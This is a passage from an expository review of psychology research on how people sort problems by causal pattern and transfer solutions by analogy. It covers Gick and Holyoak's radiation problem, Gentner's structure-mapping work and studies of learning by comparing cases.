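Dufresne, Gerace and colleagues intervened more directly by making novice physics students analyze problems in a fixed order modeled on how experts do it, using questions about principles, concepts and procedures. The students' judgments about which problems had similar solutions then became more like those of experts. If comparable students spent as long on the same problems without the imposed analysis, this study has the best design for showing cause of the physics and mathematics studies here. Even then, it would show only that this way of analyzing problems changes how people sort them. To test whether sorting by principle improves problem solving, researchers would have to train students only in sorting and then see whether they solve more problems.

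### Sorting by pattern of causes

Outside physics, often no law solves a problem, but events in very different fields can still share a pattern of causes. In positive feedback, a change has effects that make it bigger. Goldwater and Gentner, in *Analogy and Explanation in Learning Causal System Categories* (2011), give the examples of population growth and melting polar ice. More people have more children, who grow up and have children of their own. Melting ice exposes darker water, which absorbs more sunlight and melts more ice. In negative feedback, the effects work against the original change, as when a warming room makes a thermostat turn the heater off. In a causal chain, one event causes the next without looping back to the start.

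Rottman, Gentner and Goldwater (2012), in *Causal Systems Categories*, asked college students to sort descriptions of real phenomena that varied in both causal pattern and field, such as economics or biology. Novices in the physical sciences sorted mainly by field, while students with expertise in those sciences sorted by causal pattern. The researchers suggest that training in science helps people understand causal structure. But the study compared existing groups, and people who notice causal patterns easily may be more likely to study science.

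Goldwater and Gentner tested whether they could teach novices to sort by cause, in research later published as the journal article *On the acquisition of abstract knowledge* (2015). Before sorting, the novices studied a small set of real phenomena. The researchers varied whether the novices read a full causal explanation of each one and whether they compared pairs of descriptions with the same causal pattern. Neither helped much alone, but novices who had both sorted almost as well as experts. Since the researchers controlled what the novices studied, this is good evidence that the training caused the change. It also means that someone can sort like an expert after a short lesson, so sorting this way doesn't show that a person has much expertise.

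People can also match causal patterns correctly for a superficial reason. Rett, Goldwater and Walker, in *Reasoning about similar causal structures among mechanical systems* (2025), tested 256 children with machines that each had three lights. In some machines, called chains, each light turned on the next. In others, one light turned on the other two, or two lights together turned on the third. Children saw three machines and chose which of two was more like the third. Four-year-olds were right 58 percent of the time and seven-year-olds 79 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. But even the older children did well only when one of the machines was a chain. Chains had a different rhythm because their lights came on one at a time. No age group could reliably distinguish the other two kinds, which had the same pause between the first lights and the last.

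In a second experiment, Rett and colleagues made the lights on every machine come on one after another, and showed what happened when something interfered with one of the lights. For example, if the third light still came on without the second, the second couldn't be its cause. Only the eight- and nine-year-olds succeeded this time, so the younger children's apparent grasp of causes in the first experiment seems to have come largely from timing. A set of cards has the same problem if all its spring problems are energy problems.

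Causal patterns are closer to cases of risk than physics laws are, because a student uses a law to calculate an answer, while someone who reads about a disaster usually wants to know why it happened and where something similar could happen again. In a bank run, customers who withdraw their money frighten others into withdrawing theirs. Two AI companies are in a similar loop if each cuts safety testing because the other is moving faster. A newcomer who sorts by field would put the first case under banking and the second under technology, and might never connect them. Real cases are harder to sort than those in the experiments, though, because researchers choose descriptions that fit a known pattern. A real disaster may involve several patterns at once, and people may disagree about which mattered.

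The evidence fits a gradual shift much better than a strict division between novices who see objects and experts who see principles. People with more training tend to sort more cases by principle or causal pattern, but they overlap with people who have less, and the choice of cards affects how large the difference looks. Mason and Singh think that even a single scale from novice to expert is too simple, and that sorting is only one of several dimensions of expertise. To find out how newcomers to a field will sort its cases, we will have to test them on those cases.

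## Why do people fail to use an example they remember?

People in a sorting experiment can see all the cards at once, but someone who meets a new problem in ordinary life has to recall a useful example from memory. The best-known experiments on whether people do so use a medical puzzle that the psychologist Karl Duncker devised.

### The general and the doctor

A patient has a stomach tumor and will die unless his doctor destroys it. Surgery is impossible. A certain kind of ray will destroy the tumor if it arrives all at once at high intensity, but at that intensity it also destroys the healthy tissue in its path. Weaker rays spare the tissue but do nothing to the tumor. How can the doctor use the rays to destroy the tumor without destroying the healthy tissue?

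One good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumor at once from different directions, so they reach full strength only where they meet. Only two of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, both after prompting.

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) includes a story with the same solution. A dictator rules from a fortress in the middle of a country, with roads running out from it like the spokes of a wheel. A general's army is large enough to take the fortress if it attacks all at once. But the dictator has mined the roads so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general therefore divides his army, sends each group down a different road, and has them all reach the fortress together.

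| The general's story | The doctor's problem |
|---|---|
| A fortress in the middle of the country | A tumor in the stomach |
| The whole army can take the fortress | Strong rays can destroy the tumor |
| Small groups can use the roads but are too weak alone | Weak rays spare the tissue but are too weak alone |
| Many roads lead to the fortress | (Not mentioned) |
| If the whole army takes one road, mines destroy the army | If strong rays take one path, the rays destroy healthy tissue |
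| Small groups converge by different roads | Weak rays converge from different directions |

The roles do not match in the row about mines. The army corresponds to the rays everywhere else, but here the army suffers the damage, while the rays cause it. The mismatch disappears if we describe both cases slightly more abstractly, as problems where full force along a single path won't work. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the best level of detail for an analogy is the one where the two cases correspond most closely, since more detail adds mismatches and less leaves out information the solver needs. The solver also has to find a counterpart to the roads by realizing that rays can enter the body from many sides.

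### What a hint does

In their second experiment, Gick and Holyoak gave 143 psychology students the medical problem. Some students first read the general's story, were told it might give them hints, and could look back at it at any time. Of these students, 76 percent proposed at least part of the converging-rays solution, compared with 8 percent of those who read no story.

Another group read a story with the same setting and nearly the same account of the solution, but a different problem. In this version, the dictator demands a parade that every region can see and hear at once, and the general will lose his rank if it isn't impressive enough. He again sends small groups down all the roads. After this story, 49 percent proposed converging rays. People can evidently borrow a solution when the problems correspond only loosely, but a closer correspondence helps. (The stories also reduced the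 number of other solutions that people proposed.)

These students all knew that the story might be relevant. In the fourth experiment, Gick and Holyoak had 27 students memorize three stories in what appeared to be a recall study. The general's story came between one about wine merchants at a flooded river and one about twins plotting to win a race. After a short break, everyone got the radiation problem, and 12 students also got a sentence saying that one of the stories might give them a hint. Eleven of those 12 solved it. Only three of the other 15 did, but two of them gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered using the stories. Perhaps only one of those 15 noticed the analogy and used it.

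The students remembered the story. Gick and Holyoak divided it into 43 short statements, and the students with a hint had recalled about 32 of them on average, while those without a hint had recalled about 34. All 27 had recalled that the roads radiated like spokes, which is arguably the most useful detail in the story.

The fifth experiment left out the other two stories. Of the 17 students who memorized the general's story and then got the problem, 41 percent solved it without a hint. Another 20 students tried the problem for ten minutes, memorized the story, and then went back to the problem. In this group, 10 percent solved it before memorizing the story and only another 35 percent solved it afterward, even though being stuck might have made them quicker to seize on an answer. Once Gick and Holyoak told the students to use the story, the total across both groups rose to 76 percent.

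*Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer* (Holyoak and Koh, 1987) and *The Roles of Similarity in Transfer* (Gentner, Rattermann and Forbus, 1993) both summarize the 1980 paper and a 1983 sequel as showing that about 10 percent of people find the solution with no story, 30 percent after reading the story, and 75 percent with a hint. But no group in the 1980 paper scored 30 percent without a hint. The rates immediately after the story were 20, 35 and 41 percent, in groups of 15 to 20 people. The 20 percent rate was three successes out of 15, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5 percent to nearly half. The 30 percent figure is therefore only a rough guide, but the effect of the hint is large enough that small samples are unlikely to explain it.

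In the fourth experiment, nearly everyone found the right story and applied it after reading one extra sentence, so most of those who failed without that sentence had failed to retrieve the story. People can also fail to map a story onto the problem. About a quarter of the students in the fifth experiment never found the solution, even when they knew they should use the story. In the first experiment, some students read a version where the general finds one road that is always open and marches his whole army down it. The parallel solution is to send strong rays down the esophagus. One student matched the fortress to the tumor and the mined roads to the healthy tissue, and concluded that the doctor had to find the one route that would work. But she thought some tissue would always be in the way, so she gave up.

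### Matching relations instead of objects

Gentner's structure-mapping theory explains mapping more exactly. It distinguishes attributes, which describe one object (the fortress is strong), from relations, which connect objects (the army attacks the fortress). Higher-order relations connect other relations, often as cause and effect (the general divides his army because a full attack would set off the mines).

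Gentner and colleagues illustrate the distinction with three comparisons to water. "Heat is like water" is an analogy, which needs only the relations to match. Heat flows from place to place, as water does, but it isn't wet or clear. "Milk is like water" is a literal similarity because both attributes and relations match. Saying that a glass tabletop gleamed like water compares only appearances.

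The theory also says that each element of one case corresponds to just one element of the other, and that people prefer to match a connected system of relations over a collection of isolated facts. Gentner calls this preference systematicity. A computer program called the Structure-Mapping Engine puts the theory into practice. Applied to the general and the doctor, it would work roughly like this:

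1. Find every possible match between individual relations. The fortress and the tumor are both in the middle of something, and the army and the rays both overcome a target at full strength. The army and the healthy tissue are also a possible match, since each is in danger of destruction.
2. Combine the matches that are consistent with each other. The army can't correspond to both the rays and the tissue. Matching it with the rays fits more of the story, so the match with the tissue drops out.
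3. Look for parts of the general's story that connect to the matched system but have no counterpart yet in the doctor's problem, and carry them over as guesses. The general divides his army, so perhaps the doctor should divide the rays.
4. Score the whole match, with extra credit for relations that depend on other relations.

Someone still has to evaluate the guess from the third step. (To divide the rays, the doctor would probably need several machines.)

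None of this explains how the general's story comes to mind. Gentner and colleagues proposed that retrieval follows a different rule from mapping, because people judge an analogy by its relations but are reminded of an earlier case mostly by its objects.

### Hawks, eagles and supercomputers

To test this, Gentner and colleagues needed stories that varied objects and plot separately. One original story is about Karla, a hawk. A hunter shoots at her and misses because his arrows have no feathers. She offers him some of hers, and he gratefully promises never to shoot at a hawk again. There were four new stories to go with it:

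- An eagle gives feathers to a sportsman whose shots have missed her, and he promises not to attack eagles again.
- An eagle gives a sportsman feathers in return for a promise not to attack eagles. He shoots her anyway, and she sees her own feathers on the bolt.
- A country's missiles miss its neighbor, Zerdia. Zerdia offers to sell it computers, and it promises not to attack again.
- Zerdia sells its neighbor a computer in return for a promise not to attack. The neighbor attacks anyway, with missiles guided by Zerdian computers.

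All four stories contain an attack, a handover and a promise. The first two have the same kinds of characters as the original, and the first and third have the same plot, in the sense of what causes what.

In the second experiment, 36 students read 20 original stories and 12 unrelated ones. A week later they read 20 new stories, one for each original, and wrote down any earlier story that came to mind. Other students rated pairs of stories for overall similarity and for soundness, meaning how well someone could predict the second story from the first.

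| New story | Reminded people of the original | Soundness (1–5) | Similarity (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar objects, same plot | 56% | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Similar objects, different plot | 53% | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Different objects, same plot | 12% | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| Different objects, different plot | 9% | 2.6 | 2.9 |

People recalled the original story more than four times as often when the new story had similar objects but a different plot than when it had different objects but the same plot. Yet the raters judged the stories with the same plot to be sounder matches, and also more similar to the original. So the matches people remembered most often were not the ones they would have considered best.

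Gentner and colleagues checked whether students had taken in the plots and still remembered them a week later. They gave 14 other students the same reading and then asked them to choose which of two new stories best matched each original. Both new stories had objects similar to the original's, but only one had the same plot. The students chose that one 82 percent of the time, so they must have remembered the plots fairly well. Another 13 students chose between two stories whose objects differed from the original's, and they picked the one with the same plot 55 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. They had presumably learned the plots equally well, but a story about computers seldom reminded them of the one about the hawk.

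Plot may have some effect on reminding. In the first experiment, with 30 participants at MIT, stories with the same plot but different objects prompted recall 44 percent of the time, against 25 percent when both differed. Stories with similar objects but a different plot prompted recall 78 percent of the time. In a third experiment, stories with similar objects but a different plot and different events prompted recall 17 percent of the time, against 7 percent for stories with the same plot but different objects. Objects mattered more than plot in every experiment, but the effect of plot varied a good deal.

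Everyone in these experiments also knew that they were supposed to report remindings. People who aren't looking for a connection may find fewer.

### Reminding after a delay

Even the few students who used the general's story without a hint may have guessed it was relevant because a psychologist had given it to them just before the radiation problem. According to Holyoak and Koh, Spencer and Weisberg (1986) saw no sign that people carried the solution over when a delay or a change of context separated the story from the problem.

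Holyoak and Koh found that people often do use an example outside the setting where they learned it when the example and the new problem are more alike. Some sections of an introductory psychology course at the University of Michigan used a textbook that explained the radiation problem and its solution, with an illustration. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, 21 students from those sections came to a laboratory and read about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could repair the filament but would break the glass around it, and a weak laser would do neither. With no hint, 81 percent suggested aiming several weak lasers from different directions. Only one of ten students from sections with other textbooks did so.

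So people can transfer a solution after several days and from class to laboratory. The change of context was fairly mild, though, because these were psychology students doing a psychology experiment for course credit. They had also studied the radiation problem in class, which is better preparation than reading a story once. The mild change of context and the class study could have contributed to the high success rate, as could the resemblance between lasers and X-rays.

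In their second experiment, Holyoak and Koh varied the resemblance directly. Here the light bulb story was the source and the radiation problem was the target. The story had four versions, all with the same converging solution. The tool was either a laser, which resembles X-rays, or an ultrasound machine, which resembles them less. The obstacle was either that a strong beam would break the glass, which parallels the danger to healthy tissue, or that no single machine was strong enough. The tool is a surface feature, but the obstacle is part of the structure, because each beam needs to be weak only if a strong one would break the glass.

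Each student summarized one version of the story, did some unrelated reasoning problems, and then tried the radiation problem. Holyoak and Koh then gave a hint by asking what solution the story suggested. Each group had 15 or 16 students.

| Version of the story | Solved without a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
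| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

Before the hint, changing the tool reduced the success rate about as much as changing the obstacle. After the hint, changing the tool made almost no difference, but changing the obstacle still reduced the success rate. The clearest example is the group that read about ultrasound and fragile glass, where more than 40 percent could use the story but didn't until someone pointed them to it.

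Gentner and colleagues also describe an experiment by Keane (1988) in which people facing the radiation problem retrieved a story about a surgeon much more often than the one about the general. Once people had a story in mind, they were equally good at mapping either one onto the problem.

In all these results, surface features matter more for retrieval than for mapping. The results differ on how much structure helps with retrieval. It helped as much as the tool did in Holyoak and Koh's study but made almost no difference in the second of the hawk experiments. Gentner and colleagues argue that counting solutions exaggerates the effect of structure, because the count misses people who think of a story but find it useless. But Holyoak and Koh also asked students whether they had tried to use the story, and structure clearly affected those answers too. However, the students answered afterwards,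 and may have said yes more often when they had succeeded.

### A quick search and a careful comparison

Holyoak and Koh suggest that each feature a person notices in a problem activates memories that share it, and that a memory comes to mind once it is activated enough. A tumor, a doctor and a ray seldom bring a fortress to mind. On this account, experts should be better at recalling relevant examples if they notice structural features, since those can also serve as cues.

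*MAC/FAC* (Forbus, Gentner and Law, 1994) describes a two-stage computer model whose name stands for "many are called but few are chosen." The first stage compares a new case with everything in memory, using only a list of which concepts each case contains and how often each appears. The second stage runs the Structure-Mapping Engine on the few cases that score best.

The first stage can lose a good analogy, as a simplified example shows. Suppose someone reads the story in which Zerdia's neighbor attacks and misses, and Zerdia offers it computers. We can summarize the story as two countries, one attack, one handover, one promise and two causes. The reader remembers the hawk story, which has the right plot, and a story about two other countries, which has the same events but the wrong plot.

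1. For each remembered story, multiply its count for each concept by the new story's count, and add up the results.
2. The hawk story shares an attack, a handover, a promise and two causes, so it scores 1 + 1 + 1 + (2 × 2) = 7.
3. The story about countries shares all of that and two countries as well, so it scores 7 + (2 × 2) = 11.
4. Keep the best match and anything within 10 percent of it. The cutoff is 9.9, so the hawk story is out.

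The second stage would have scored the hawk story higher, but it compares the new story only with the one about countries. The first stage can't distinguish the right plot from the wrong one because its lists record that two things cause something but not what causes what.

Such a search is fast, which matters if a person has thousands of memories to go through. It also works well when cases that look alike tend to work alike. A car that makes the same noise as last year's broken car may well have the same fault. The search does worst on examples like Gick and Holyoak's, where the story is about a distant subject and looks little like the problem.

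Gentner and colleagues tried the model on nine of their 20 sets of stories, and it retrieved the four kinds of story in the same order of frequency as people did. This is only limited support for the model, because they designed it to reproduce the pattern they had found in people. The match shows that such a mechanism could explain the results, but other mechanisms might too.

### What scientists do in practice

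Kevin Dunbar, a psychologist who studied scientists at work, often saw them use analogies based on structure. *How analogies are generated* (Blanchette and Dunbar, 2000) reports three experiments investigating why people in laboratory studies mostly recall examples by superficial similarity, while people in real-world settings generate analogies from deep structural features. If the difference comes from something artificial in the laboratory task, people may be much better at using what they know than the radiation experiments suggest.

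Lack of expertise may be one reason. Most participants in the laboratory studies were undergraduates facing an unfamiliar problem, while a scientist has spent years learning which features of an experiment matter. In the sorting studies, people with more training tended to group problems by principle, so they might also search memory by principle. But the evidence on retrieval is mixed. According to Gentner and colleagues, Novick (1988) gave expert and novice mathematicians practice problems that included misleading lookalikes of a later problem. Both groups often thought of the lookalikes first, but the experts rejected them more quickly. Expertise seems to have helped them more with judging a remembered problem than with retrieving the right one.

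A second explanation is that scientists generate their own sources. In the laboratory, a participant succeeds only by thinking of the one source the experimenter picked, while people outside it can use anything they have learned. Suppose, for illustration, that a scientist knows 100 cases that would each help with a problem, and each has a 5 percent chance of coming to mind. If the chances are independent, the scientist will think of at least one of them more than 99 percent of the time. An observer would see frequent structural analogies even though the scientist overlooked about 95 good sources. The laboratory results and the observations of scientists could therefore both be correct.

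A participant in Gick and Holyoak's first experiment shows how this can happen. He had read the general's story, but said he got the idea of converging rays from an advertisement about repairing expensive light bulbs with lasers from different angles. He also saw the parallel with the general, so it is uncertain which source gave him the idea. If he was right, he had found a good source of his own, about lasers, which are much more like X-rays than an army is. Holyoak and Koh later based their light bulb problem on his remark.

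Besides retrieving a whole case from memory, people who produce their own analogies can change parts of the target until they have a simpler case, or think of several sources and mention only the best. So an experiment in which people produce structural analogies on request doesn't measure how likely they are to be reminded of a particular case unprompted.

The third explanation is that observers get a biased sample. They can record an analogy only if someone says it aloud, so they miss the superficial remindings that scientists silently discard and the useful cases that nobody thought of. The setting also affects which analogies people voice. In one psychology research group, analogies between very different fields never figured in the reasoning at lab meetings, yet speakers at formal colloquiums used them often. A colloquium speaker has had time to look for a good comparison and may have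 found it only after solving the problem. Analogies between very similar fields were still an important source of new ideas in the lab group. Under any of these explanations, such analogies are the easiest to retrieve, because the source and the target share surface features as well as structure.

That overlap complicates the objection from fieldwork. If a biologist compares two viruses because they share a mechanism, the analogy is structural, but the word "virus" may have brought it to mind. To show that the shared structure prompted the recall, we would need cases in which the source and target look different, and a count of how often people knew a suitable source but didn't think of it. Experimenters can make that count because they know what their participants have read. Experiments are therefore the better guide to what happens when someone has learned a single example and later meets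 a problem that looks nothing like it.

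## What helps people carry an idea from one case to another?

People who remember a story but don't think to use it may need to learn it better. Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, tested this idea with the radiation problem. They gave people a single story, such as the one about the general, and tried to help them form a schema by having them summarize the story, stating its principle, or adding a diagram. The principle is roughly that if you can't apply a large force from one direction, you can apply many small ones from different directions at the same time.

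Needham and Begg (1991) report that people rarely used the solution unprompted, even when the experimenter had spelled out the principle or drawn it. In Pedone et al. (2001), people saw diagrams without a story. Before a hint, about 10 percent found the converging-rays solution, the same as with no source. After a hint, about 70 percent did. The diagrams evidently held enough information to solve the problem, but most people didn't think of them without a hint.

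### Two stories instead of one

Gick and Holyoak also had people read two stories with the same solution and write down what the stories had in common. In the second story, a fire chief puts out a blaze by having a circle of firefighters throw many buckets of water at once. People who did this were more likely to solve the radiation problem than people who read one story, both before getting a hint and overall.

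Everyone who read two stories in that study also had to compare them, so the benefit could have come from the second story alone. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989), in *Overcoming Contextual Limitations on Problem-Solving Transfer*, separated the effect of comparing stories from the effect of reading a second one. Some of their 77 students read both stories, while others read one of them and an unrelated story about wine merchants. Half of each group then described how their two stories were similar. The table shows the percentage who found the converging-rays solution.

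| What students read and did | Before a hint | In total |
|---|---|---|
| Two matching stories, compared | 47 | 68 |
| Two matching stories, not compared | 16 | 74 |
| One matching story and one unrelated, compared | 16 | 53 |
| One matching story and one unrelated, not compared | 25 | 30 |

Few students who read two matching stories without comparing them used what they had learned until someone told them to. After that hint, they did about as well as students who had compared the stories. So comparison seems to have helped mainly with noticing that the stories were relevant. Each group had only 19 or 20 students, so one student changes a result by about five percentage points.

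People who wrote better comparisons of the stories were also more likely to solve the problem, with or without a hint. Gick and Holyoak rated each comparison as a good, intermediate or poor schema by looking for three elements of the solution: the forces converge, each force is small, and they act at the same time.

Few of Catrambone and Holyoak's students wrote good schemas, so the researchers counted any description with at least one of the three elements as appropriate. In the first experiment, seven of the 12 students who wrote an appropriate description solved the problem before the hint, compared with two of the other seven. That difference could easily be chance. A later experiment with a delay gave stronger evidence: six of the 15 who wrote one solved the problem before the hint, compared with one of the other 18. But researchers can't randomly assign people to write a good description,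 and students who write one may be more attentive or better at puzzles, so the schema may not explain all of the difference.

### How comparison produces a schema

Comparison can change what people notice even about familiar things. In *Reviving Inert Knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) recall an earlier study in which people described cigarettes as paper cylinders filled with tobacco. When people compared cigarettes with time bombs, they wrote that both do their damage after a period when nothing seems wrong.

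Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, divide the process into five steps. With the general and the fire chief, they would go roughly like this:

1. Someone asks the learner to compare the stories.
2. The learner searches for things the stories have in common. Both have a leader, an emergency and a happy ending, as well as the features that matter.
3. The learner lines up the parts that play the same role. The fortress corresponds to the fire, the army to the water, and the small groups of soldiers to the buckets.
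4. The learner keeps what corresponds and drops what doesn't. The dictator and the mines have no counterpart in the fire, so they go.
5. Later, a new problem brings the reduced version to mind, and the learner lines it up with the new problem.

The third and fourth steps look like this, based on the model answers that Catrambone and Holyoak gave some of their students:

| The general | The fire chief | What remains |
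|---|---|---|
| The fortress | The fire | A target |
| The whole army | All the water | A force large enough to overcome it |
| Only a small group can use each road | Only one bucket can come from each position | Only a small force can come from each direction |
| One group is too weak | One bucket is too little | A small force is not enough |
| The groups arrive together by different roads | The buckets land together from all sides | Small forces converge at the same time |
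| Mines will destroy a large force | (Nothing) | (Nothing) |

The last row shows that comparison can also remove something useful. In the radiation problem, strong rays destroy healthy tissue, and the closest parallel in either story is the mines. A learner who keeps only what the two stories share loses the idea that full force does damage on the way to the target. The remaining idea is less specific, but it still fits the medical problem.

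Gentner and colleagues explain that a schema should also be easier to retrieve because a larger proportion of its features match a new problem. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a remembered story has ten features, and a new problem shares four of them, all relations. The match is 40 percent. If comparison has stripped the story down to those four relations, the match is 100 percent. This explanation works only if retrieval depends on the proportion of features that match, since the number is four either way. It can't be the whole explanation, because the diagrams had no soldiers or fortress to lower the proportion, and people still didn't think of them.

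Alfieri and colleagues mention that comparison may instead help people understand each case more deeply. Someone who sees why the buckets must land together may better understand why the general timed his attack. They would then remember two stories they understand well, without necessarily having formed a general rule.

### After a delay or in a new setting

In Catrambone and Holyoak's first experiment, students got the problem right after the stories, so they may have guessed that the two were connected. In the second experiment, 97 students read two stories and then spent about 30 minutes on a questionnaire for a different study. Some then got the problem, while others returned a week later to a different room and did another unrelated task first. Among students who had compared the stories, the proportion who solved the problem before a hint fell to 11 percent after 30 minutes and 7 percent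 after a week. Neither rate was reliably higher than the 10 percent expected with no story.

After the hint, the total share of students who had solved the problem was 71 percent in the 30-minute group and 47 percent in the one-week group. Catrambone and Holyoak conclude that the change of context, more than the passage of time, was the main obstacle, because nearly all unprompted use had already disappeared after half an hour and one unrelated task. Time did seem to make the stories harder to apply once students knew they were relevant, especially for those who had written poor descriptions. After a week, even with the hint, only two of the eight students with poor descriptions solved the problem, compared with five of the seven with appropriate ones.

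In their third experiment, Catrambone and Holyoak tried to restore the transfer lost after the delay by rewording the radiation problem. In the earlier version, a large dose of rays would destroy the tumor. In the new one, the rays would destroy it if they all reached it at once. Arriving all at once is part of the solution in both stories, so the new wording gave students a structural cue. It helped only those who had written appropriate descriptions. Of these students, 40 percent solved the problem before the hint, compared with 6 percent of the others.

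The fourth experiment also changed how students compared the stories. One set of questions asked how the goals, obstacles and methods were alike. A more detailed set took students through the solution and asked, for example, why it mattered that all the soldiers, and all the water, arrived together. In one exercise, students read a sentence about the fortress and a matching one about the fire, then wrote a third that replaced the specific words with general ones. In the model answer, "a target" replaced the fortress and the fire, and "a large force" replaced the soldiers and the water.

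Students who got the detailed questions also had to solve a third problem using the stories. In this problem, an aquarium designer wants visitors to see a model of the *Titanic* in a dark tank, but a bright spotlight would disturb the fish. The solution is to aim several dim lights at the model from different places. With the new wording as well, 53 percent of these students solved the radiation problem before getting a hint, compared with 18 percent with the old wording.

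At most 10 percent of the students who got the less detailed questions found the solution, with either wording. They had also read model answers with all three elements of the solution and tried to reproduce those answers from memory. It seems that someone can read a correct account of what two cases share, write it out again, and still not think of it half an hour later.

The fifth experiment used the detailed questions, the new wording and a one-week delay. Eleven students read the aquarium story with its solution, and twelve tried to solve it before seeing the solution.

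| Preparation (students who compared the stories) | Delay | Solved before a hint | Solved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two stories, general comparison | None | 47% | 68% |
| Two stories, general comparison | 30 minutes | 11% | 71% |
| Two stories, general comparison | 1 week | 7% | 47% |
| The same, with new wording | 1 week | 23% | 62% |
| Three examples, detailed comparison, new wording | 1 week | 74% | 91% |

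The 74 percent is impressive after a week, but it comes from 23 students, with no control group. We also can't tell from the experiments whether the third example, the detailed questions or the combination made the difference. The aquarium story's beams of light resemble rays more than soldiers do, which could have given it an advantage, but Catrambone and Holyoak report that in an unpublished experiment it worked no better on its own than one of the original stories.

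Practice at applying the stories may have helped a little. Ten of the 12 students who worked on the aquarium problem solved the radiation problem before the hint, compared with seven of the 11 who only read the solution. Novick and Holyoak (1991) describe a proposal that would explain this difference, that successfully using one example to solve another problem itself produces a schema for both. But the difference between such small groups could be chance, and reading three solved examples was enough for most students.

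### Comparing two cases or reading them one at a time

Negotiation is a more practical test because people can use the same principle to settle many different disputes. Two people who disagree about the future can make a contingent contract, in which the terms depend on what happens. For example, if a band expects to fill a theater and the owner doubts it, they can agree on a fee that rises with ticket sales. Novice negotiators tend not to think of such contracts, even after being introduced to them.

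Gentner and colleagues taught contingent contracts to 124 management consultants who averaged about 15 years of work experience. Everyone read the same two cases on consecutive pages. One group was asked to think about the similarities and describe the key parallels, and the other to describe what was happening in each case separately. The consultants then paired up within their group and negotiated a deal in a new setting, where a contingent contract would benefit both sides.

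Fifty-nine percent of the pairs who had compared the cases made a contingent contract, against 33 percent of those who had studied them separately. Both groups had read the same material, and the researchers saw no difference in how long they spent on it. This is good evidence that comparing the cases helped, though with only 62 pairs the true difference could be from about 2 to 50 percentage points. After studying the cases and before negotiating, everyone also tried to recall an example of the same principle from their own experience. The comparison group did this better, so recalling a third example may have contributed to the result.

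This was also an easier setting for transfer than the radiation studies. The consultants had come to learn negotiation and knew when they read the cases that they were about to negotiate, so they had good reason to expect the cases to be useful. The experiment shows that comparison helps people apply an idea they have just learned in training, but not whether they would think of it a month later in a client's office.

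Most earlier negotiation experiments also found a benefit from comparison. Alfieri and colleagues calculate an effect of 0.74 standard deviations in favor of comparison for an experiment by Loewenstein, Thompson and Gentner (1999). They give 0.58 and 0.07 for two experiments with business-school students by Gentner, Loewenstein and Thompson (2003). The 0.07 averages several measures, so it may hide a benefit on one of them, but on its face, comparison made almost no difference in that experiment.

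### How large is the benefit?

Alfieri and colleagues combined 336 statistical tests from 57 experiments and found an average benefit of 0.50 standard deviations from comparing cases. Some learners in the other groups studied the same cases one at a time, while others studied a single case, received ordinary instruction, or studied nothing. For instance, the figure for Catrambone and Holyoak's fourth experiment is the difference between students who read and compared two stories and students who read none, so it includes the benefit of reading the stories.

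The published range for the average, 0.44 to 0.56, is probably too narrow. Alfieri and colleagues calculated it as if the 336 tests were independent, but they acknowledge that many came from the same people. They also list the same effect and range for a 2004 experiment and the experiment with the consultants, so they may have counted one set of data twice, though that would matter little among 57 experiments.

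They checked 15 features of the studies and found four that reliably went with larger benefits: looking only for similarities rather than for differences as well, receiving the principle after comparing, working with perceptual material, and being tested immediately. The last result agrees with Catrambone and Holyoak's finding about delays.

The timing of the principle is perhaps the most useful of the four for teachers. A principle stated first takes up working memory, and learners may check each case against it instead of comparing the cases with each other. Learners who get the principle after the cases already have the relevant features in mind and can use it to correct any rule they had started to form. This may be why stating the principle did so little for people who had read only one story, and it fits Goldwater and Gentner's finding that explanations and comparisons worked well only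 together.

The distance of transfer made no reliable difference to how much comparison helped, although comparison should help more with far transfer than with near transfer if it works by producing an abstract schema. Whether learners got a general prompt or guided questions also made no reliable difference, although detailed questions seemed to help a great deal in Catrambone and Holyoak's experiments. These results don't settle either question, because the studies differed in many ways at once, which could have hidden a real effect.

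Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, review experiments in mathematics classrooms and cite the 2013 meta-analysis as confirmation that comparison helps across many subjects. Students can also compare different methods for the same problem instead of comparing different problems. In one experiment that Alfieri and colleagues describe, seventh-grade students studied two ways of solving the same equation and explained why both gave the same answer and why one was preferable. Students can learn from such comparisons when each method is worth using.

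### Comparing when the new problem has arrived

All of this requires someone to plan the comparison before the idea is needed. But most people facing a problem have already learned what they know, usually one case at a time. To test whether comparison could still help them, Gentner and colleagues asked the consultants for an example of the same principle from their own experience.

There are two explanations of why comparing examples helps with later problems, and they make different predictions about recalling earlier events. The first is that comparison leaves a schema in memory that matches relevant cases better than either original example does. The second is that comparison changes how people understand the cases they meet afterward, so that they take in the structure. If only the second is right, comparison can't help people recall an event from years ago, because they stored it before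 they learned what to look for.

Comparison did help people recall such events. The table shows how many people produced an example with all the elements of a contingent contract in three experiments:

| Experiment | Compared two cases | Did not compare |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the consultants) | 35 of 64 (55%) | 21 of 60 (35%) |
| 2 | 14 of 19 (74%) | 5 of 17 (29%) |
| 3 | 18 of 36 (50%) | 10 of 64 (16%) |

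In the third experiment, some of the people who did not compare cases had read only one. Gentner and colleagues found parallel effects in two further experiments, where they supplied the memories by having people learn a set of examples first.

The results fit the first explanation, though comparison may not have made the memories easier to recall. The instructions asked for an example of "the same principle," and people who hadn't grasped the principle could not know which of their memories qualified. Among the consultants who compared the cases, 44 stated the full principle and 35 recalled a full example. The numbers were also close among the other consultants, at 24 and 21. Perhaps comparison mainly helped more people understand the principle, and anyone who understood it could find an example about equally well.

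Kurtz and Loewenstein (2007) also studied comparisons people make when they face the new problem. Alfieri and colleagues put the benefit there at 0.60 standard deviations, with 155 participants. In practice, someone stuck on a problem could look for a second problem like it, even an unsolved one, and ask what the two have in common before searching memory for a solution.

### What comparison can't do

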